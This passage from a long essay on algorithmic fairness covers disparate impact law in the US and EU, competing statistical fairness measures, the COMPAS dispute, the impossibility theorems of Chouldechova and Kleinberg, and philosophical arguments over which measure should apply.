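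States disagree about whether the law should ban unintended discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating, while Texas bans AI only if someone develops or deploys it with the intent to discriminate, according to the National Law Review. Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and health care on 17 September 2026. They said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them. In other states, people may have to find a lawyer and bring the case themselves.

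### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under its 2000 directive on race, this occurs when a neutral practice "would put persons of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage", unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. "Necessary" is a stricter standard than the reasonable purpose that would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel. The word "would" also helps small groups, because claimants can use statistics but don't have to wait until enough people have been harmed for a gap to become statistically significant.

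In the *CHEZ* case (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered where a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters. The company normally put them about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in a mostly Roma district it put them six or seven metres up, where residents couldn't read them. A woman who ran a shop in the district, and who wasn't Roma herself, complained. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The court held that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had chosen it because of ethnicity. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, and a national court would have to decide whether a less harmful measure would have worked.

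The directive doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, so it offers little help to most visa applicants whom a government ranks by passport.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, policing, migration and credit scoring, must examine their data for likely biases and take steps to prevent them. The list of high-risk uses doesn't name tenant screening. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer could keep using an old hiring model unchanged for years after the deadline. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

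A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, but European data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The same amendment adds Article 4a, which allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, and in many cases to correct it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the conditions. Sensitive data may be used only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must be kept secure, and the developer must delete it after correcting the bias. A developer who later retrains the model may have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

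Article 4a treats checking for bias as a safeguard, but it only permits developers to check and does not require them to. American policy is moving away from such checks. The EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforces, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects that checking every practice for unequal effects brings race into decisions that should ignore it.

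## Measures of fairness and the proof that they conflict

A developer who has data on people's ethnicity, as the EU's Article 4a may now allow, can compare how a system treats different groups, but still has to decide what to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. A system can pass one and badly fail another, and for the most common measures this is often mathematically unavoidable.

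### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas below, P(flagged | A) is the probability that the system flags a member of group A. Any further conditions after the bar limit which members are counted. "Outcome" means that the person has the outcome the system is meant to predict, such as missed rent.

- Selection-rate parity: the system flags the same share of each group.
  P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
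- Equal error rates: the false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate.
  P(flagged | no outcome, A) = P(flagged | no outcome, B)
  P(not flagged | outcome, A) = P(not flagged | outcome, B)
- Equal precision: a flag is right equally often in both groups.
  P(outcome | flagged, A) = P(outcome | flagged, B)
- Calibration: a given score corresponds to the same rate of the outcome in both groups.
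  P(outcome | score s, A) = P(outcome | score s, B), for every score s

Equal error rates and equal precision are easy to confuse because each wrongly flagged person raises the error rate and lowers precision, as the ten reliable applicants did in the first rental example.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define equal error rates in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and call the measure equalized odds. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, it requires that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. If borrowers flagged as likely to default are refused, equal opportunity amounts to equal false positive rates across groups.

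A calibrated score doesn't guarantee equal precision across groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of tenants who score 60 fall behind with the rent, and 90 per cent of those who score 90 do. A landlord rejects applicants with either score. If half of the rejected applicants from group A scored 90, precision in that group is 75 per cent. If three-quarters of those from group B scored 90, it is 82.5 per cent.

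### Measures that protect individuals

All four measures compare group totals, so a system can satisfy them and still treat particular people badly. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another and still meet selection-rate parity, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision to 1 for people who are completely different. The system may decide partly by chance, so M(x) stands for person x's probabilities of each decision. The rule is:

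D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent.

The invented firm that replaced applicants' group with their district breaks this rule if the distance depends only on the aptitude test. Two applicants who both score 80 are at distance zero, but the firm interviews the one from the north and rejects the one from the south. But if the distance were based on the managers' old marks, two equally able people from different groups would count as different, and the firm could treat them differently without breaking the rule. Dwork and colleagues call finding a suitable distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the distance to be public, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights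 organisation could propose it.

Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compares each person with an imagined version of herself in another group. For a person with features x in group a, it requires:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | x, a), for every possible prediction y

Ŷ(a) is the prediction a person gets as a member of her own group, a, and Ŷ(b) is the prediction she would have got if she had belonged to group b and everything that follows from group membership had changed accordingly.

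The paper's example is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, let a driver's liking for red equal her aggression, plus two points if she belongs to that group. The test for a member whose liking for red is seven has three steps:

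1. Work out the hidden cause from what is known. Her aggression must be five.
2. Change her group and leave her aggression alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group. Her liking for red falls to five.

A premium based on red cars would fall with it, so that premium is unfair. A premium based on aggression would stay the same. But the insurer can't observe aggression and can infer it only from race and car colour together, so leaving race out of the data would create the unfairness.

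This test can catch proxies that a paired audit misses. For example, a rule against long career gaps fails the test if women have more gaps because they usually do the child care. But somebody has to specify what a protected trait causes, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this takes strong assumptions. An insurer and a regulator with different causal models could disagree about whether the same premium is fair.

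### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between measures became widely known through COMPAS, software made by Northpointe that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scored defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and other information. In Broward County, Florida, courts used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) described two people arrested there for petty theft. A Black woman of 18 who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle scored 8, while a white man of 41 who had served five years for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for stealing from a warehouse.

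Two cases prove little, so the reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, from which anyone can calculate all the rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
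| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

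Northpointe replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both races, as the last row shows. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated. Northpointe called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. A judge who sees a rating doesn't yet know what the defendant will do, so precision is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust the rating.

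ProPublica accepted that precision was about the same for both groups but stood by its conclusion because the error rates differed among defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, 45 per cent of Black defendants had been wrongly rated higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica then confused the two measures, writing that 45 per cent of Black defendants rated higher risk "were misclassified". The correct figure is 37 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for white defendants rated higher risk.

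Both sides had calculated their main figures correctly from the same flawed table. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many people who had been arrested again, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

The gap in false positive rates was also not due to ProPublica's choice of threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps at other thresholds too, and among people charged with minor offences. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

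### Why equal precision forces unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that four of the rates in the table depend on each other. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p:

1. The number of people who have the outcome is p × N. The system correctly flags p × N × (1 − false negative rate) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. With a precision of 80 per cent, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
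3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives.
4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the people who don't have the outcome, (1 − p) × N.

N cancels out, which leaves:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If a system has the same precision and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a system has a precision of 80 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent. Its false positive rate is 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

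| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Don't have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, although precision and the false negative rate are the same for both groups. The designers can remove this gap only by creating another. If they keep precision at 80 per cent and flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate is also 5 per cent, the system will catch only 100 of the 500 people in that group who have the outcome, a false negative rate of 80 per cent. If they instead let the false positive rate in group B rise to 20 per cent, the system will flag 160 people there correctly and 160 wrongly. Precision will then be 50 per cent in group B and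 still 80 per cent in group A.

Chouldechova tested the equivalent changes on COMPAS. Matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to about 70 per cent. She also reinterpreted the scores so that both kinds of error were equally common in both groups. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, precision stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose to 69 per cent for Black defendants, so a higher-risk rating no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

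The headline of that article slightly overstates the result. With these base rates, some gap was inevitable, but not one as large as ProPublica found. If precision and the false negative rate had been equal, the formula implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

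### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to systems that either flag a person or don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
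- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. For the two groups of 1,000 above:

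Group A: 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y
Group B: 800x + 200y = 200, so x = (1 − y)/4

If people with the outcome score 0.7 on average, those without it average 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B. The two equations share only one solution, where y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the equations would be identical and any solution would work for both groups.

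Neither exception is much use in practice. Nobody can predict perfectly who will miss the rent or commit a crime. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but the simplest way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a landlord choose between applicants. Equal base rates also don't guarantee fairness. The two groups in the first rental example had the same base rate, but the software still wrongly flagged reliable minority applicants far more often. The impossibility results don't justify that gap.

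Developers can also equalise base rates in their data without changing them in the world. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to do this. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they used data from audit studies.

The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without a computer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that their definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

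### Selection-rate parity and longer checklists

Selection-rate parity also conflicts with the other measures. If the system has a 20 per cent rate for each kind of error in both groups of 1,000, it flags 500 people in group A (400 correctly and 100 wrongly) and 320 in group B (160 correctly and 160 wrongly). To flag equal shares of both groups while keeping their error rates equal, it would have to flag people with and without the outcome at the same rate, and its flags would then be no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this pair of measures because of how practitioners currently use them.

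When base rates differ between groups, calibration also rules out equal average scores, because each group's average calibrated score is its base rate. Smola and Smola bring these results together to show that, when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of selection-rate parity, equal error rates and calibration, if each has to hold at every threshold or score.

They also prove a broader result, which gives their paper its title. If two groups' data differ at all, a system that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria will violate some criterion that isn't on the list. An auditor therefore can't certify a system as fair in every respect by working through a checklist, even when base rates are equal. But a criterion in this proof can be almost any comparison of the groups' data, even the average length of applicants' street names, which could differ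 without wronging anyone. The theorem is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but it doesn't show that every system treats somebody unfairly.

### What the proofs assume

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the label is an arrest, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 40 per cent of each of two groups commit another crime, and that police catch 90 per cent of offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36 and 24 per cent. The measures will then conflict when calculated from the records, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate and the measures need not conflict for actual crime.

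Kusner and colleagues propose a more radical solution. They argue that if belonging to a group causes part of the difference in outcomes, a fair system shouldn't try to predict that part. It should predict only from causes unrelated to the group, and on those the groups have equal base rates by construction. This removes the conflict only for the new target. A lender who adopts it will still lose money when borrowers default for reasons that discrimination helped to cause.

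The proofs also don't show which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and either a gap in precision or a gap in false positive rates satisfies the formula. The choice depends on how each kind of error affects people.

### How large the conflict is in practice

Few people would call a system unfair because its error rates differed between groups by half a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even if the three conditions need to hold only approximately. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must come close to equal or the score must come close to perfect prediction. This result does not establish how much base rates can differ, or how imperfect the score can be, when the permitted gaps are a few percentage points wide.

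In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if small differences between groups are tolerated, many models have nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. They suggest that, depending on the use, people may accept a difference in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They tested this in theory and on five real datasets. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites such work to argue that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-off.

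The formula shows why the size of the difference in base rates matters. If the base rate in group B were 40 per cent instead of 20, both groups could have a false negative rate of 20 per cent, with a precision of 80 per cent in group A and 77.5 per cent in group B. Their false positive rates would then be 20 and 15.5 per cent, so the groups would differ by less than five points on all three measures. With the original base rate of 20 per cent, letting group B's precision and false negative rate differ from group A's by up to five points would raise group B's false positive rate only from 5 to about 7 per cent, still far below the 20 per cent in group A.

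These calculations show which combinations of rates are possible, but not whether a model can reach them with the available data. Bell and colleagues' experiments are therefore more useful evidence, though five datasets are too few to establish how often real systems have this much leeway.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, asked a different question, which is how much accuracy an agency loses by making a system fairer. They studied four programmes with limited places:

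- mental health outreach in Kansas for 500 people at risk of going to jail
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils in El Salvador who might drop out of school
- help for 1,000 American classroom fundraising appeals that might fail

Being flagged benefited people in these programmes, so the researchers wanted each programme to reach the same share of the people who needed it in every group, which means equal false negative rates. With the original models, the share reached in the Kansas programme was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the largest disparity, in El Salvador, was about 250 per cent. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group, which greatly reduced the disparities on later data. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

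This is good evidence that fairness by one measure can be achieved with very little loss of accuracy. But Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only that measure and judged the result by overall precision, not by precision in each group, so their findings aren't evidence that the measures agree with each other.

Limited places can also make the conflict look smaller than it is. Bell and colleagues found that more models met their tolerances when a programme had fewer places. Suppose the system in the example still has a precision of 80 per cent but catches only a fifth of the people with the outcome in each group. It wrongly flags 25 of the 500 people without the outcome in group A and 10 of the 800 in group B. The false positive rates are 5 and 1.25 per cent, a gap of less than four points, which many auditors would accept. But people without the outcome are still four times as likely to be flagged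 in group A as in group B. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures unfairness by this ratio instead of the gap, because the ratio can be large even when the gap is small if error rates are low.

An auditor should therefore report both the gap and the ratio. The gap shows how many extra people in each hundred the system harms, and the ratio shows how unevenly it spreads that harm. Both were large for COMPAS, which rated 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants as higher risk.

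## Which measure of fairness should apply

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on most of the figures for COMPAS but disagreed about which ones mattered. Each measure of fairness depends on a moral claim about how people should treat those they score, so arithmetic can't settle the disagreement.

### Should a score mean the same for everyone?

Calibration lets a decision-maker read a score the same way for everyone. COMPAS scores ignored sex, although women reoffend less often than men with similar records. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) shows that in Broward County, women who scored 7 reoffended about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for men. A judge who treats everyone with a 7 alike is too harsh on the women or too lenient on the men.

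A company can produce calibrated scores for a group while knowing very little about its members. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for flats. In each group, 50 people have a 10 per cent risk of falling behind with the rent and 50 have a 50 per cent risk. The company studies group A carefully and scores everyone correctly. In group B it looks only at the postcode and gives everyone the group's average, 30. The scores are still calibrated, because 30 per cent of the people who score 30 do fall behind. If the landlord rejects anyone who scores above 25, he accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. Of the 70 people in each group who would have paid, he turns away 25 from group A and all 70 from group B. Comparing the two groups' error rates reveals this difference, which a calibration check would miss.

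A defender of calibration can answer that the scores should also be calibrated within smaller groups, such as people in group B who have always paid on time. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that there is no natural point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. In Hu's example, a score of 8 should mean an 80 per cent risk, and the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, scores 8. Among people with that score, the risk is 80 per cent for white people, 67.5 per cent for women and 70 per cent for white women of 20. Philosophers call the question of which figure applies to Emily the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated in every group she belongs to.

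Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration gives each person's score a fixed meaning. It is less effective against the weaker claim that if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a judge has no reason to read them differently by race. Hu calls that cold comfort to the person with the score, but calibration removes one reason for treating people unequally.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman raises a different objection: calibration and equal precision concern what we should believe about someone, while fairness mostly concerns what we do. To adapt one of her examples, a jury may be 70 per cent sure that John punched Bill. It should find John liable if Bill sues him, but acquit him if the state prosecutes, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages. The evidence is the same in both trials, but the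 right decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Should innocent people run equal risks?

A defendant who would never have committed another crime can reasonably object if her race doubles her risk of going to jail by mistake. Hellman cites the philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who argue that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Her own, narrower proposal is to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each protected group, because this ratio can show how heavily an institution weighs each mistake. For example, airport security searches many innocent passengers to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas the traditional maxim in criminal trials is that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent person suffer.

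For COMPAS, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate among Black defendants and about half the false negative rate among white defendants. It looks as if the courts put more weight on avoiding false negatives for Black defendants, as airport security does, and on avoiding false positives for white defendants, as criminal trials do.

Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes to show why. About 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent, they test 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of White Americans. Among people without diabetes, they test 79 per cent of Asian Americans and 67 per cent of White Americans, so the false positive rates differ by 12 points even though every patient faces the same threshold.

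A single threshold treats people with the same risk alike. An error rate also counts people whose risk is far above or below the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost any groups with different spreads of risk, the best threshold produces different selection rates and different false positive rates.

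Doctors could screen 75 per cent of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 per cent for White Americans. This would harm people in both groups, because doctors would miss some Asian patients who needed the test and inconvenience some White patients with a test they didn't need.

The screening argument is convincing for diabetes, where the patient who puts up with the blood test also benefits if it finds something. Jail is different because it harms the defendant to protect other people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues limit the argument to decisions without such effects on others. They address competing interests separately, using college admissions, and show that several popular fairness definitions would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise choose. But the better policy requires the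 college to pursue diversity openly, and since 2023 American colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions.

Hellman replies that unequal error ratios are a good reason to look for unfairness, though they don't prove it. The arrests used to label people as reoffenders may reflect where police patrol. Even an accurate label may compound an old injustice, as it would if people abused as children reoffended more often and a parole board counted the abuse against them.

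### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the measures on an invented case in which the predictor is obviously fair. Everyone gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the chance on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5, regardless of the room.

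Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
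| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, all except calibration. Its results differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to 50/50. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since half the coins in each room land heads. Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

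*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that a coin's label describes that coin alone, because anyone can toss it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it estimates his risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think judging someone by other people's behaviour needs a justification. It might be justified only if the harm from mistakes is spread proportionately across groups, and equal error rates could be a way to ensure that.

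Hedden's second version partly answers them. It replaces the coins with a calibrated score for reoffending, which may come from other people's data, and again assigns people to the rooms at random. The error rates may still differ, even though nobody has suffered because of their room. But chance produces large differences only when the rooms are small. Two rooms of ten thousand people would have almost the same mix of risks and nearly equal error rates. A wide gap between two large groups therefore means membership is connected with risk, or with how well the system measures it, and somebody should find out why. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects people's lives.

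Some philosophers don't think calibration is necessary either. Hu describes an example by Benjamin Eva in which old drivers are safer than young drivers with the same risk score, but at another score the error favours the old. Eva considers the scores fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. He proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Hu replies that a careful old driver gets little consolation from the luck of a careless one. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates in all but trivial cases. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) describe a different weakening of calibration,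 called "spanning", that can be satisfied together with equal error rates.

### Should we trust the records or assume groups are equal?

Hedden notes that selection-rate parity is widely rejected, because even a perfect predictor would violate it when base rates differ between groups. But a predictor that matches the records perfectly also reproduces any errors in them. In 2016 Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described two assumptions people make about such data. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the data reflect people's real abilities or risks. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups don't really differ, and that any gap in the data comes from how society measured them.

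An employer can turn away capable people whether it trusts its records or assumes that two groups are equally capable. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 80 interviews, and the employer can rank the people within each group correctly. Its records suggest that 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B could do the job. If it trusts the records, it interviews 50 from group A and 30 from group B. If it assumes the groups are equal, it interviews 40 from each. If the records are right, the equal split turns away ten capable people from group A and interviews ten from group B who can't do the job. If there are really 40 capable people in each group, trusting the records turns away ten capable people from group B and interviews ten from group A who can't do the job.

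Evidence from outside the records can help in choosing a measure. In Oakland, the drug-use survey suggested that groups used drugs at similar rates, while the arrest records did not. In the American health study, the cost label understated how ill Black patients were, but an assumption of equal health would have done so too. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and already had 17.7 per cent of the automatic places, so selection-rate parity would have taken places away from the sicker group.

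### Who counts as alike?

Individual fairness may not avoid these arguments about groups, because someone has to decide which people are similar, and that choice can build in old prejudice. Hellman thinks the approach can show whether decisions are rational, but not whether they treat people as equals. Eva shows in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that individual fairness is closely related to his own measure of group fairness. The best defence of the approach is that a published definition of similarity gives critics something specific to challenge.

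Counterfactual fairness compares how a person was treated with how the same person would have been treated if she had belonged to another group. In a 2019 law review article, Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this misunderstands race, which is a set of social relations and not a feature that can be switched while the person stays the same. For example, Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, went to Morehouse, a historically Black college. If we change only his race, he becomes a white Morehouse graduate, which is very unusual. If we also change his college, neighbourhood and upbringing, it is hard to say in what sense he is the same applicant.

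This objection mostly doesn't apply to paired audits, because they change only what an employer sees, such as a name. Another reply is to change the trait's effects only along certain causal paths. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a college might accept that race affects admission through academic preparation, but not through access to test coaching. The college must still make a moral judgement about which paths are legitimate. Strictly enforcing such ideas can also have absurd results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that one prominent definition would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

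### Is a measure the wrong place to start?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped write a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning, now doubts much of the field's approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that comparing groups has pushed other questions aside. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it might still be wrong to jail people for crimes they haven't committed, or to use a score they can't understand or contest. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk score can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it.

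Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Such a tool could treat every race equally and still be useless. Castleman and colleagues' test of whether language models pick the better candidate didn't cover these products.

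Narayanan also thinks scholars can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should settle how far a company should make up for centuries of segregation.

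Ben Green, who studies public policy and information at the University of Michigan, has argued for "substantive" fairness, which means examining the inequality around a decision and whether an algorithm would reduce it. In his new book, *Algorithmic Realism*, he urges data scientists to judge systems by their effects in the world. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green recalls helping to build a model for Memphis that identified run-down properties in need of investment. The city lacked the money to act on the predictions and the web platform soon stopped working, problems that no fairness measure would have detected.

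The economist Maximilian Kasy says in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. By that standard, a lender that correctly refuses every unprofitable borrower is unbiased, even if its refusals widen inequality. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

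A regulator could reply that it needs something it can measure. Hedden points out that anyone who has a system's predictions and the actual outcomes can check the statistical measures, even if the company keeps the software secret. It takes far longer to find out whether a screening product has made a city more equal, and the company can blame the housing market if it hasn't. Narayanan himself credits scrutiny of disparities with some successes, such as Meta's changes to its advertising system, and says that campaigners have found it harder to win rights of appeal.

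This reply justifies measuring disparities, but it doesn't justify making one measure a legal requirement. A 2019 Idaho bill, which failed, would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. A developer could have complied by making worse predictions for one group. A fixed measure can also miss unfairness. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) notes that a fair procedure and an unfair one can look identical to someone who compares only predictions and outcomes. Narayanan's textbook treats the measures as diagnostic tests and never as constraints. Hellman takes a similar view of error ratios, as does Hedden of the measures his predictor violates. A regulator can use the measures this way by requiring companies to publish the figures and explain large gaps.

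*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) takes a position between asking engineers to build just societies and asking them to focus only on model performance. It holds that engineers are responsible for how fairly a model predicts, even though they can't decide on their own what a just society would look like. This division of work seems sensible, since an engineer can stop a company from scoring one group by postcode alone, but only a legislature can decide whether to jail people before trial.

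### An interview, a tenancy, a visa check and a patrol

When an employer fails to interview a capable applicant, the applicant bears nearly all the harm, because the employer usually has other good candidates. This favours equal opportunity, under which capable applicants have the same chance of an interview whatever their group. But an employer whose only evidence of ability is past hiring decisions or managers' ratings doesn't know who is capable. Until it finds better evidence, it should treat a gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate.

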